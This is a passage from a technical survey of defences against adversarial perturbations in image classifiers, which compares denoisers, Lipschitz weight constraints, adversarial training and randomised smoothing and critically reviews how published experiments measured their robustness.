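which measures how far the loss near an image departs from a straight-line prediction. A small value leaves less room for the misleading gradients that can make weak attacks fail. With this penalty, ResNet-152 scored 47.0% at 4/255, more than seven points above both of the other retrained networks, and its clean accuracy was three points higher than theirs. Training also took 7 hours instead of the 36 that adversarial training needed on the same hardware. At 16/255 the penalty did not help, and the network scored 6.1%.

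Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, found a reason why ordinary untargeted attacks may make the denoising blocks look more robust than they are. Suppose an image can move towards two wrong classes, A and B. Brightening a region raises the score for A, but never enough within $\varepsilon$ to change the prediction, while darkening it can change the prediction to B. An attack that follows whichever wrong class has the highest score may start where the region is brighter, keep moving towards A and never reach B. In a simple example with two such classes and two random starts, this attack succeeds 75% of the time. Their alternative, MultiTargeted, runs a separate attack for each wrong class and always finds B.

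Ordinary PGD misses more adversarial examples when fewer wrong classes are within reach. The denoising blocks seem to reduce the number within reach, since they improve resistance to randomly targeted attacks. On the first 1,000 ImageNet test images at 16/255, the published network with blocks was more robust than the one without under ordinary PGD, but the two were on par under MultiTargeted with the same amount of computation. Gowal and colleagues point out that this does not contradict the original results, which concern a different kind of attack. Their re-evaluation and the one by Qin and colleagues are independent of Xie and colleagues but not entirely of each other, because several researchers worked on both.

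A third evaluation, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019), compared eight ImageNet classifiers under untargeted white-box attacks. The ResNet-152 with denoising blocks did best. The others included networks that used JPEG compression, random resizing or ensemble adversarial training. Dong and colleagues took the result as evidence for PGD adversarial training. They did not test the same network without the blocks, so the ranking does not show what the filters added.

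### Robust ImageNet networks from 2022 to 2026

Most of the progress in more recent networks has come from training and size. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) applied adversarial training to XCiT, a family of attention-based networks. The largest one did worse than a smaller one until the researchers changed its training attack to two-step FGSM. It then reached 47.60% accuracy under AutoAttack on the RobustBench images, with perturbations limited to 4/255. The paper also lists a robust Swin-B, another attention-based network, at 47.42%.

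*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) describes four other networks from public collections. All four were trained on three-step PGD attacks at 4/255. ResNet-101 had a relatively short training schedule, while the other three trained for 300 epochs with stronger random image augmentation. The scores come from the same 1,000 validation images.

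| Network | Weights | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

ViT-B/16 and Swin-L are vision transformers. ConvNeXt-L is a convolutional network without self-attention or denoising blocks, but it comes within about two points of Swin-L at almost the same size. A gap that small is uncertain with 1,000 images. High robust accuracy evidently doesn't require an operation like the non-local filter, though the two designs differ in too many ways to show whether it helps a little. Even the plain ResNet-101 scored higher under AutoAttack than the retrained ResNet-152 with denoising blocks scored in Qin and colleagues' tests, although the two were tested on different images.

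RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard has hardly changed since 2024. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 30 robust networks on it, the newest from 2024. Their average accuracy was 73.1% on clean images and 46.7% under AutoAttack. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by an average of 8.5 points compared with ordinary training of the same designs.

The highest-scoring of the 30 does filter its features, but in a much simpler way than Xie and colleagues proposed. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, take a network that has already been through adversarial training and leave its weights alone. They pass the training images through it once to find each channel's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Before every activation function they then insert the rule

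$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma\\ a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Values close to the mean are common and carry little information, so replacing them with the mean should remove small perturbations while discarding little information. A search finds the $\alpha$ that gives the highest robust accuracy without noticeably lowering clean accuracy. On ImageNet, this filter raised AutoAttack accuracy from 59.56% to 62.12% at 4/255. It also added 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on CIFAR-100, both at 8/255.

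This comparison isolates the filter's effect better than Xie and colleagues' comparison does, because the network has the same weights with and without the filter. The 62.12% for Swin-L is not comparable with the 62.3% that Reznik and colleagues list for Swin-L without the filter, because the test images differ. The unfiltered network scores 59.56% on RobustBench's images, so the choice of images changes the result as much as the filter does.

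The rule can also amplify perturbations. If $\mu$ is 0.2 and $\alpha\sigma$ is 0.25, moving a value from 0.3 to 0.4 has no effect, because both become 0.2. But moving it from 0.44 to 0.46 changes the output from 0.2 to 0.46, which is 13 times the original change. This factor has no limit near the threshold, so the filter has no finite Lipschitz constant.

The filter's gradient is another reason for caution. Amini and colleagues add the filter only after training because its gradient is zero wherever it replaces a value with the mean. This also hinders attacks that rely on gradients, which can make the robustness score misleading. AutoAttack offers some protection because one of its attacks uses no gradients, but using BPDA to replace the zero gradient would be a more direct test.

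## Experiments that compare denoisers with weight constraints directly

Most of the results so far come from different networks, images and attacks, so they don't show whether denoisers or weight constraints work better. In *Controlling the Complexity and Lipschitz Constant Improves Polynomial Nets*, Zhu, Latorre and colleagues (2022) tested both kinds of defence on the same network with the same attack, and the weight constraint performed much better. The network has an unusual design, which matters when judging the result.

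### A network made of products

Polynomial networks multiply several weighted sums of the pixels together instead of using activation functions such as the ReLU. One attraction is that they only add and multiply, which some encryption schemes let a computer do on encrypted data.

For an image $z$, written as a list of pixel values, the network computes

$$f(z) = C\,\big(U_1z\circ U_2z\circ\cdots\circ U_kz\big),$$

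where $\circ$ multiplies lists entry by entry and $k$ is the degree of the polynomial. Each matrix $U_i$ turns the pixels into a list of hidden values, and $C$ turns the product of these lists into class scores. The comparison with denoisers uses a network of degree four, called PN-4.

A polynomial keeps getting steeper as its input grows, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. Zhu and colleagues therefore assume that pixel values lie between −1 and 1. For such images they prove that, under the maximum norm,

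$$L \le k\,\|C\|_\infty\prod_{i=1}^{k}\|U_i\|_\infty .$$

The norms multiply as they do in the product bound for ordinary networks. The extra factor $k$ appears because a perturbation alters all $k$ weighted sums at once. Suppose every matrix has a norm of 1 and the four sums behind one hidden value all equal 1. A perturbation of 0.1 can lower each sum to 0.9, and the product then falls to $0.9^4 = 0.656$, a change of 0.344, which is within the bound of 0.4.

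The same norms also cap every score at $\|C\|_\infty\prod_i\|U_i\|_\infty$. The bound on the change in a score is $k\varepsilon$ times this cap, however tight the limits are. At an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, this is 40% of the cap for degree four and 100% for degree ten, so at degree ten the bound cannot rule out a change of label for any input. As with the linear score in the first section, tighter limits help only if training under them produces larger margins relative to the norms.

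### Projecting the weights row by row

The operator norm here is the largest row sum of absolute weights, so Zhu and colleagues can bring a matrix under a limit $\lambda$ by replacing each row separately with the nearest row whose absolute weights add up to at most $\lambda$. To find that row, they subtract the same amount from the size of every weight in the row and set any weight smaller than that amount to zero.

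With a limit of 1 on the sum of absolute weights, the projection changes the row (0.9, −0.6, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.65, −0.35, 0, 0). It shrinks the two larger weights by 0.25 in absolute value and sets the other two to zero. Dividing the whole row by 1.8 would also meet the limit but would keep all four weights. Because the projection drops small weights, each hidden value depends on fewer pixels.

Training runs for 100 passes through the data. The first 50 are ordinary training, and the rest apply the projection after every tenth update, which adds little computation. The method also works for convolutional layers. Farnia and colleagues found that limiting a kernel's Euclidean norm can leave the layer's norm several times too high, but Zhu and colleagues prove that the kernel's norm and the layer's norm are equal under the maximum norm. Each output value uses each kernel weight at most once, so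 the sum of absolute weights is the same.

### The Fashion-MNIST comparison

Fashion-MNIST contains 28×28 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. PN-4 classified 87.3% of the clean test images correctly without any defence. The table gives its accuracy under FGSM, with what are presumably standard deviations over repeated training runs.

| Defence | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | FGSM, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
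| None | 26.5 ± 3.1% | 12.9 ± 2.7% |
| Gaussian filter | 18.8 ± 3.1% | 14.1 ± 2.8% |
| Median filter | 19.7 ± 3.2% | 14.0 ± 2.0% |
| Guided denoiser | 29.7 ± 5.4% | 22.9 ± 5.7% |
| One weight limit for all matrices | 58.1 ± 1.6% | 46.4 ± 1.0% |
| Separate limit for each matrix | 64.0 ± 1.3% | 55.1 ± 3.7% |

An $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 is about 13 steps out of 255 if the experiments use the pixel scale of the theory, from −1 to 1, or about 26 if they use a 0–1 scale.

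The two filters made no measurable difference at size 0.1 and lowered accuracy by about seven points at size 0.01. The guided denoiser raised accuracy by ten points at 0.1 and three points at 0.01, but its results varied so much between runs that the smaller gain could be chance. Even the single weight limit did about twice as well as the guided denoiser at both sizes.

Zhu and colleagues also compared the single limit with two penalties, again on PN-4. The PGD attacks take 20 steps of size $\varepsilon/10$.

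| Training | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 12.9 ± 2.7% | 5.6 ± 1.8% | 0.2 ± 0.2% |
| Weight decay | 13.8 ± 3.7% | 5.0 ± 2.4% | 0.3 ± 0.2% |
| Jacobian penalty | 17.9 ± 6.5% | 12.2 ± 5.6% | 1.3 ± 1.3% |
| One weight limit | 46.4 ± 1.0% | 49.6 ± 0.6% | 29.0 ± 2.3% |

In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, weight decay did not help, and the Jacobian penalty helped a little. The guided denoiser outperformed weight decay. The advantage over denoisers therefore comes from the hard limit and does not extend to weight regularisation in general.

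### How the test treated the denoisers

Zhu and colleagues say that they used Gaussian and median filters for feature denoising, as Xie and colleagues did, but they do not say where in the network they placed the filters. The placement matters because PN-4 is fully connected. In a feature map, neighbouring values usually describe neighbouring parts of the image, but PN-4's hidden values come in an arbitrary order, so filtering neighbouring values would mix unrelated features. Filtering the input image would make more sense, but it would be a different defence from the one Xie and colleagues designed.

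The filters were also tested without the adversarial training that Xie and colleagues had combined them with, so their poor scores here do not contradict the earlier gains.

The paragraph does not specify the guided denoiser's training attacks, perturbation sizes or network design, or whether FGSM followed the gradient through the denoiser. In the oblivious tests by Liao and colleagues, the guided denoiser brought accuracy under FGSM at 4/255 back to within about a point of the clean figure. In this experiment, it recovered only three of the 61 points lost at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01. The difference suggests that either the denoiser was badly trained for this task or the attack took it into account.

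The second possibility would make the comparison fairer, because the attack on the constrained network used that network's own gradients. It would also mean that a single attack step removed most of the denoiser's protection. More steps would probably have reduced the guided denoiser's accuracy further, since PGD reduced it to zero on ImageNet.

### Reasons to doubt the constrained network's scores

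The constrained PN-4 scored 49.6% under 20-step PGD and 46.4% under FGSM at the same $\varepsilon$. A higher score under PGD than under FGSM is one of the standard warning signs of a weak test. Zhu and colleagues tested three polynomial networks on each of four greyscale datasets. PGD did more damage than FGSM to all twelve unconstrained networks, but less to eight of the twelve constrained ones. Many of those differences are within the error bars, but the difference for PN-4 on Fashion-MNIST exceeds them.

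PGD may have got stuck on the constrained networks. Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed beyond ten steps and concluded that the weight limit withstands stronger attacks, but accuracy would also level off if PGD were stuck. They ran two other attacks, including a targeted version of PGD that AutoAttack uses, but in one-step form, so these add little evidence.

Another possible explanation is that the two scores belong to different networks. Zhu and colleagues trained networks with many limits. The best clean accuracy came with a limit of around 3, and the best accuracy under attack with a limit of around 1. If each entry in their tables is the best result for that test, the constrained PN-4's 87.3% clean accuracy and 46.4% accuracy under FGSM come from different networks.

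Their experiment with recordings of musical notes supports this reading. The constrained network's accuracy was 80.3% on clean recordings, 22.25% under FGSM at 0.1 and 22.27% under PGD. The spread between runs was 0.04 points under FGSM and 0.00 under PGD. These steady scores suggest that the network gave the same answer to every note and that about 22% of the notes belonged to that class. No attack can lower the accuracy of such a network, but it is useless as a classifier and could not have scored 80.3% on clean recordings. On Fashion-MNIST, where the ten classes are equally common, a constant answer would score only 10%, so the 46.4% must reflect some real classification. How much clean accuracy was lost to reach that score is uncertain.

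Another problem is that Zhu and colleagues chose the separate limits using one of the two attacks in the comparison. They tried five values for each of the four matrices, which gives at least 625 combinations, and kept the one that did best on Fashion-MNIST under FGSM at 0.01. The best of so many noisy results will tend to overstate the true accuracy, so 55.1% may be somewhat too high. They also reused the winning limits on two other datasets, which is a fairer test. Compared with a single limit, the separate limits raised accuracy by 5 to 12 points on MNIST and on K-MNIST, which contains handwritten Japanese characters. Separate limits therefore do seem to help against FGSM.

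The unconstrained network may also have been unusually fragile, which would make any working defence look more effective. On MNIST, FGSM at 0.01 reduced the accuracy of the group's convolutional polynomial network from 98.3% to 22.7%. In a later paper from the same laboratory, *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022) trained a similar network of the same degree with weight decay. They proved that no perturbation up to 0.015 could change its correct answer on 96.3% of 1,000 test images. Weight decay is unlikely to explain the gap, since it did not help PN-4 on MNIST in the earlier paper. The two convolutional designs may differ in detail, but the later result shows that a fourth-degree polynomial network can stay accurate at 0.01.

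Abad Rocamora and colleagues add that the PGD tests in the earlier paper cannot verify robustness. They found adversarial examples for their own networks very easily at an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.1.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and with adversarial training

On CIFAR-10 the gains were much smaller. The convolutional polynomial network classified 65.1% of clean images correctly without a limit and 65.2% with one. Under FGSM at 0.1, accuracy was 6.0% without a limit, 15.1% with one, 3.3% with the Jacobian penalty and 1.3% with weight decay. Under PGD at 0.3, the limit raised accuracy from 0.4% to 11.7%, which is barely above the 10% that a constant answer would score on CIFAR-10's ten equally common classes. These perturbations are very large, as even 0.1 is more than three times the maximum RobustBench allows on the 0–1 scale. Zhu and colleagues did not test the denoisers on CIFAR-10.

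Adversarial training affected the results more than either denoising or weight constraints did. The next table compares adversarial training, using FGSM as the attack, with a single weight limit on PN-10, a network of degree ten. The E-MNIST dataset contains handwritten letters.

| Images | Training | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-MNIST | Weight limit | 37.1% | 37.9% | 20.5% |
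| | Adversarial training | 78.3% | 68.4% | 35.6% |
| | Both | 78.6% | 68.5% | 42.2% |
| K-MNIST | Weight limit | 41.8% | 39.6% | 25.2% |
| | Adversarial training | 70.9% | 60.9% | 30.8% |
| | Both | 71.1% | 61.2% | 33.1% |
| MNIST | Weight limit | 70.0% | 73.6% | 55.4% |
| | Adversarial training | 91.9% | 87.4% | 62.0% |
| | Both | 91.9% | 87.4% | 64.0% |

Adding the limit to adversarial training made almost no difference at a perturbation size of 0.1, but it added two to seven points at 0.3, three times the size used in the FGSM test. Adversarial training alone beat the limit alone in every test, often by more than 20 points. As expected, PGD did more damage than FGSM to every adversarially trained network.

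A comparison between a denoiser and a weight constraint, each combined with adversarial training, is missing. The gains that Xie and colleagues measured on ImageNet cannot be used for this comparison because their images and attacks were too different from those in the other experiments.

### A denoiser and a smoothness penalty under the same adaptive attack

Eight years earlier, Gu and Rigazio had run a small comparison in which the attack definitely took the denoiser into account. Against attacks on the MNIST classifier alone, their autoencoders reduced a convolutional network's error rate from 100% to 2.6%, compared with 0.9% on clean digits.

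They then joined the autoencoder to the classifier, attacked the combination and measured how large a perturbation was needed to fool it almost every time. Because the combination was easier to fool than the classifier alone, they gave up on separate denoisers and added a smoothness penalty to the classifier's own training:

$$J + \sum_{j}\lambda_j\left\|\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial h_{j-1}}\right\|_2 ,$$

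where $h_j$ is the list of values that layer $j$ produces. The matrix of derivatives describes how strongly a small change in one layer affects the next, so the penalty discourages error amplification layer by layer. They called the result a deep contractive network. The table gives the average distortion, a per-pixel measure of the perturbation's size, that the attack needed. Higher is better for the defender.

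| Classifier | No defence | With autoencoder | With smoothness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 100 | 0.084 | 0.049 | 0.107 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.102 |
| Classifier built on an autoencoder | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.106 |
| Convolutional | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.106 |

The autoencoders reduced the distortion needed to fool the network by 41 to 60%, while the penalty increased it by 8 to 27%. Both defences raised the error rate on clean digits by about the same amount, at most half a percentage point. Gu and Rigazio suggest that the autoencoder adds weaknesses of its own because it is trained without any information about the classification task. The guided denoiser is trained using the classifier's outputs, but it also failed against adaptive attacks.

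The smoothness penalty's gains are modest, and part of them could come from any training that makes the network less sensitive. For the network with two layers of 200, adding random noise to every layer during training raised the distortion to 0.099, compared with 0.102 for the penalty. The penalty also closely resembles the Jacobian penalty that did poorly in Zhu and colleagues' tests. A survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), notes that Gu and Rigazio tested only one family of attacks and that much stronger ones have appeared since. This weakens the case for the penalty but does not strengthen the case for the autoencoders, which failed even against the older attack.

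### Rounding, median filtering and a weight penalty

Lipschitz control and denoising can also work together. Lin and colleagues' defensive quantisation rounds internal values and adds a weight penalty that pushes each layer's singular values towards 1, much as the Parseval method does. They tested the network with and without each part, so their results separate the two effects.

The network was a 28-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, and the attack was FGSM at 8/255. With no defence, accuracy under attack was 39.3%. Rounding alone lowered it to between 8.5% and 30.2%, depending on the number of levels. The penalty alone raised it to 49.1%, and the best combination of penalty and rounding reached 51.8%. Rounding thus harmed the ordinary network but added up to 2.7 points to the penalised one. This fits their explanation that rounding helps only while the perturbation stays small.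 The penalty also raised clean accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%.

They compared this defence with feature squeezing, which here meant rounding colours to five bits and applying a 2×2 median filter. The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of up to 8/255. The PGD attack takes ten steps, and the transferred version comes from a separately trained network with a different architecture.

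| Defence | FGSM, white-box | PGD, white-box | PGD, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 1% | 64% |
| Feature squeezing | 35% | 2% | 70% |
| Internal rounding and weight penalty | 53% | 4% | 50% |
| All of these | 48% | 6% | 70% |
| PGD adversarial training | 46% | 44% | 83% |
| PGD adversarial training, internal rounding and weight penalty | 53% | 50% | 86% |

The weight penalty with rounding is 18 points more accurate than the filter under white-box FGSM but 20 points less accurate against transferred attacks. Both fail almost completely under white-box PGD. In this comparison, Lin and colleagues' method lowered black-box accuracy from 64% to 50% on the network without adversarial training, although they write that it consistently improves black-box robustness.

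These results are a useful check on Zhu and colleagues' table, which covers only FGSM. On a standard network, an 18-point lead under FGSM shrank to two points when the attacker took ten steps. The analogy is imperfect because Lin and colleagues used a penalty, while Zhu and colleagues used a hard limit. After adversarial training, the penalty and rounding still added six points under PGD, a more reliable gain because the network already had some real robustness.

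### Blurring and penalties against stickers on road signs

The attacks above may change every pixel slightly. Raju and Lipasti (2019), in *BlurNet*, studied an attacker who instead puts black and white stickers on a stop sign. The stickers can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes, but they cover only a small part of the sign. They produce isolated spikes in the network's first layer, and blurring removes such spikes well.

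Raju and Lipasti first computed the attack on an undefended road-sign classifier, then tested it on the same network with a blur added. The attack succeeded on 90% of 40 stop signs without the blur, 67.5% with a 5×5 blur on the input image, and 17.5% with the same blur on the first layer's feature maps. But the feature-map blur also lowered accuracy on unaltered signs from 100% to 87.5%.

To avoid that drawback, they trained new networks to smooth their own feature maps. Some had an extra filter layer whose weights were penalised so that it would act as a blur. Others had no filter layer, only a penalty on rough feature maps, such as total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring values. Training then makes the first layer's weights do the smoothing, so this defence uses regularisation to get the effect of a denoiser.

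The following table gives the attack's success rate for whichever wrong label was easiest to produce. A lower rate means a better defence. In both columns, the attacker knows the network. The adapted attacks either restrict the sticker to smooth patterns or add the defence's penalty to the attacker's objective.

| Defence | Standard sticker attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | not applicable |
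| Learned 5×5 filter | 47.5% | 75% |
| Learned 7×7 filter | 30% | 35% |
| Penalty on fine detail in feature maps | 10% | 47.5% |
| Total variation penalty | 17.5% | 20% |
| PGD adversarial training | 20% | 27.5% |

The penalty on fine detail performed best until the attacks were adapted, after which the total variation penalty did. Under the adapted attacks, the total variation penalty and adversarial training differed by only three of the 40 signs, or 7.5 percentage points, and the wide filter was not far behind. The results do not clearly favour penalties over filters, and none of the defences limits the weights' norms.

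Ordinary PGD, with ten steps and an $\varepsilon$ of 8/255 on every pixel, succeeded every time against all of the smoothing defences. Raju and Lipasti had expected this, since their defences assume that the perturbation is confined to one area. They conclude that defences should be designed for particular kinds of attack. A ranking of blurring against other defences therefore holds only for the kind of perturbation tested.

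### More recent comparisons

Recent writers tend to compare denoisers and weight constraints by the type of evidence behind them. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of Lipschitz-bounded networks, groups denoisers with other defences that looked effective against known attacks until stronger or better-tuned attacks weakened them. It favours networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant because they have guarantees. This is a reasonable argument for preferring one kind of evidence, but it does not show which defence stops more attacks on the same network.

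Gai, Wang and Zhang (2024) argue in *OTAD* that an attacker can follow gradients through a purifier, and that a purifier needs a good generative model, which is hard to train on small datasets. They also argue that strict Lipschitz limits during training keep networks from fitting even CIFAR-10 well. Their method instead trains an ordinary network first and imposes smoothness afterwards. For each new image, it finds the most similar training images and looks up the features the network assigned to them. It then solves an optimisation problem to find a feature for the new image that a smooth function through those neighbours could produce.

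Gai and colleagues report better results than adversarial training and Lipschitz networks on several datasets. Their design needs careful testing for two reasons. It solves an optimisation problem, which can leave an attacker without a useful gradient, so a standard attack might fail even if the model is not robust. The smoothness condition also applies to only one set of neighbours at a time, so the output might jump if a small perturbation changes which training images are nearest.

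## Provable guarantees from denoisers and from Lipschitz-bounded networks

A certificate proves that no perturbation shorter than a stated length, called the radius, changes the classifier's answer for a given image, however good the attack is. Both Lipschitz-bounded networks and denoisers can provide certificates. If a network's Lipschitz constant is known, the radius can be calculated from the gap between its two highest scores. With a denoiser, an ordinary classifier can certify a radius from a vote over many noisy copies of the image. All radii in this section are Euclidean lengths, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

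A certificate proves that a classifier's prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and certifies at a given radius.

### A radius from the score margin

Suppose a network has a Lipschitz constant of $L$ and an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$. The list of class scores then moves by a Euclidean distance of at most $L\|\delta\|$. The attacker does best if the whole movement goes into lowering the top score and raising the runner-up by equal amounts, which shrinks the gap between them by $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|$. With $M$ for the original gap, or margin, the label cannot change within

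$$R = \frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L} .$$

A margin of 0.5 with a Lipschitz constant of 1 gives a certified radius of $0.5/1.414 = 0.35$. The calculation uses only the network's output scores, so certifying an input takes one forward pass.

A large margin certifies a useful radius only if the network's Lipschitz constant is known to be small. The product bound on AlexNet's constant was roughly 790,000, so even a margin of 10 would certify a radius of only 0.000009. *Lipschitz Thinking* compares two networks on a single CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but its margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 certified a radius of about 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

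Training must also encourage large margins, because limiting the Lipschitz constant is not enough on its own. One common loss subtracts an offset, typically $\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$, from the correct class's score before computing the usual loss, so the loss is low only when that score exceeds the others by enough to certify a radius of $\varepsilon$.

### A radius from a vote under noise

Randomised smoothing puts no limit on the network's weights. It turns any classifier $f$ into a smoothed classifier $g$, which returns the class that $f$ chooses most often when Gaussian noise is added to the image:

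$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; \mathbb{P}\big[f(x+z)=c\big], \qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most frequent class and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that $g$ gives the same answer everywhere within

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If $p_A$ is 0.99 and the runner-up gets the remaining 0.01, the two terms are 2.33 and −2.33. With a noise level $\sigma$ of 0.5, the radius is $0.25\times4.65 = 1.16$.

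The formula comes from the worst case. Of all the classifiers that answer A on 99% of the noisy copies, the easiest to attack has a flat boundary 2.33 standard deviations from the image, a distance of 1.16. Moving the image straight towards that boundary reduces A's share of the votes as fast as possible, and the share falls to half when the image reaches the boundary. A's share falls more slowly if the boundary has any other shape.

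The proof holds for any classifier $f$, including one that contains a denoiser. An attacker who knows the denoiser's weights can follow gradients through it, as Athalye and Carlini did with the guided denoiser, but cannot change the prediction within the certified radius. A poor denoiser lowers $p_A$ and shrinks this radius, but the guarantee still holds. Purifiers such as DiffPure also add noise and remove it, but their published scores were measured by attacking them, not certified by this vote.

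*Lipschitz Thinking* shows that smoothing is itself a way to bound a Lipschitz constant. For any base classifier, $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance. Limits on the weights also provide such a bound, but only for a specially built network. With $\sigma=0.5$, each of the two terms in the example changes by at most 2 per unit. The gap of 4.65 therefore shrinks by at most 4 per unit and stays positive up to a distance of 1.16.

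Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender counts votes on a large sample of noisy copies and uses a cautious lower bound, usually with a 0.1% risk of overestimating. If 9,900 of 10,000 copies vote for A, the bound is about 0.987 and the radius in the example falls to about 1.1. Even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of at most $3.2\sigma$ with 10,000 copies and $3.8\sigma$ with 100,000, so large radii require strong noise.

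### Denoised smoothing

That noise is too strong for an ordinary classifier. On a 224×224 colour image, noise with a $\sigma$ of 0.5 has a typical Euclidean length of 194, about 170 times the certified radius of 1.16. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) confirms that certified accuracy falls sharply if the classifier was trained only on clean images. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images. In *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), Salman, Sun and colleagues instead left the classifier unchanged and put a trained denoiser in front of it.

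They tried two losses. One is the squared pixel difference between the denoised image and the clean one. The other, the stability loss, compares the classifier's output on the denoised image with the label it gives the clean image:

$$\mathbb{E}\;\ell\big(F(D(x+z)),\,f(x)\big),$$

where $D$ is the denoiser, $F$ gives the classifier's probabilities and $\ell$ is the usual classification loss. This is the idea behind the guided denoiser of Liao and colleagues, and it again beat the pixel loss on CIFAR-10. The difference lies in what the denoiser has to remove. The guided denoiser learned to undo particular attacks, and new attacks defeated it. The denoiser of Salman and colleagues only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defence itself adds, and an attacker has no control over that noise.

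The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet for a ResNet-50, with clean accuracy in brackets. Each entry uses the noise level that worked best at that radius.

| Base classifier | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no denoiser | 4% (12%) | 0% (0%) |
| Denoiser trained on substitute classifiers | 31% (56%) | 12% (34%) |
| Denoiser trained through the classifier itself | 33% (60%) | 14% (38%) |
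| Classifier trained on noisy images | 52% (70%) | 39% (62%) |

The denoiser made certificates possible but did much worse than retraining the classifier, although it came close on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.25, with 56% against 59%. Because the gap between the second and third rows is small, a customer of an image-recognition service can build the defence without access to the service's weights. Salman and colleagues demonstrated this on four commercial services, including Google's and Microsoft's.

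### Ready-made diffusion denoisers

Two years later, better denoisers reversed the ranking. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined a public diffusion model with a public classifier, without training either. A diffusion model learns to estimate the clean image at many noise levels. They used the level that matches $\sigma$, ran the model once on each noisy copy and passed the estimate to the classifier.

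This method certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, where the best earlier method had reached 57%. It certified 54.3% at 1.0 and 29.5% at 2.0. At 3.0 it certified only 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for an earlier method that trained classifiers on noisy images. The paper's explanation is that when the noise is very strong, diffusion models generate content that was not in the original image, and this content can belong to another class.

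The same problem explains why they ran the model only once. Diffusion models normally remove noise over hundreds of steps and add a little fresh noise at each. The full process made sharper pictures, but the classifier recognised them less often because each addition of noise destroys some information about the original. Several steps can still help if they add no noise. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 1.0$, an 18-step sampler that added no noise raised a Wide-ResNet's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, though it ran the diffusion model 35 times per copy.

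Some of the gain over earlier work came from strong classifiers pretrained on much larger image collections. Carlini and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 with a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10 images. At a radius of 0.5, its certified accuracy was 55.7%, compared with 63.0% for a pretrained vision transformer. After both were briefly fine-tuned on denoised images, the Wide-ResNet reached 63.8% and the transformer 65.5%. Most of the transformer's advantage therefore came from being more robust to imperfections in the denoiser's output.

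Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, examined those imperfections. If the true noise is $\sigma\epsilon$ and the model estimates it as $\sigma\hat\epsilon$, the classifier receives

$$x + \sigma(\epsilon-\hat\epsilon),$$

so any error in the estimate goes straight into the image. They argue that a loss on the classifier's outputs would suit the denoiser better than pixel error, but retraining a diffusion model that way costs too much. They instead search for noise that leads to the worst denoised images, much as PGD searches for perturbations, and train the classifier on the results. They report higher certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

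*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lets the noise level vary between images, and *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) extends the proof to denoisers that take many guided steps. Both still rely on diffusion models.

### Lipschitz-bounded networks from 2023 to 2026

Networks with certified margins were confined to small images until *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) introduced a better way to handle residual blocks. For an ordinary block, $x+g(x)$, adding the Lipschitz constants of the two parts usually gives a bound that is far too high. The paper's network, LiResNet, makes $g$ a single convolution with no activation function inside the block, so the whole block is linear and power iteration can estimate its norm directly. With 18 blocks on CIFAR-10, LiResNet certified 66.6% of images at a radius of 36/255, compared with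 60.1% for a network with ordinary residual blocks.

The next table follows the same radius, 36/255 or 0.14, through four networks.

| Network | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet (2023) | 82.1% | 70.1% | 45.6% | 35.0% |
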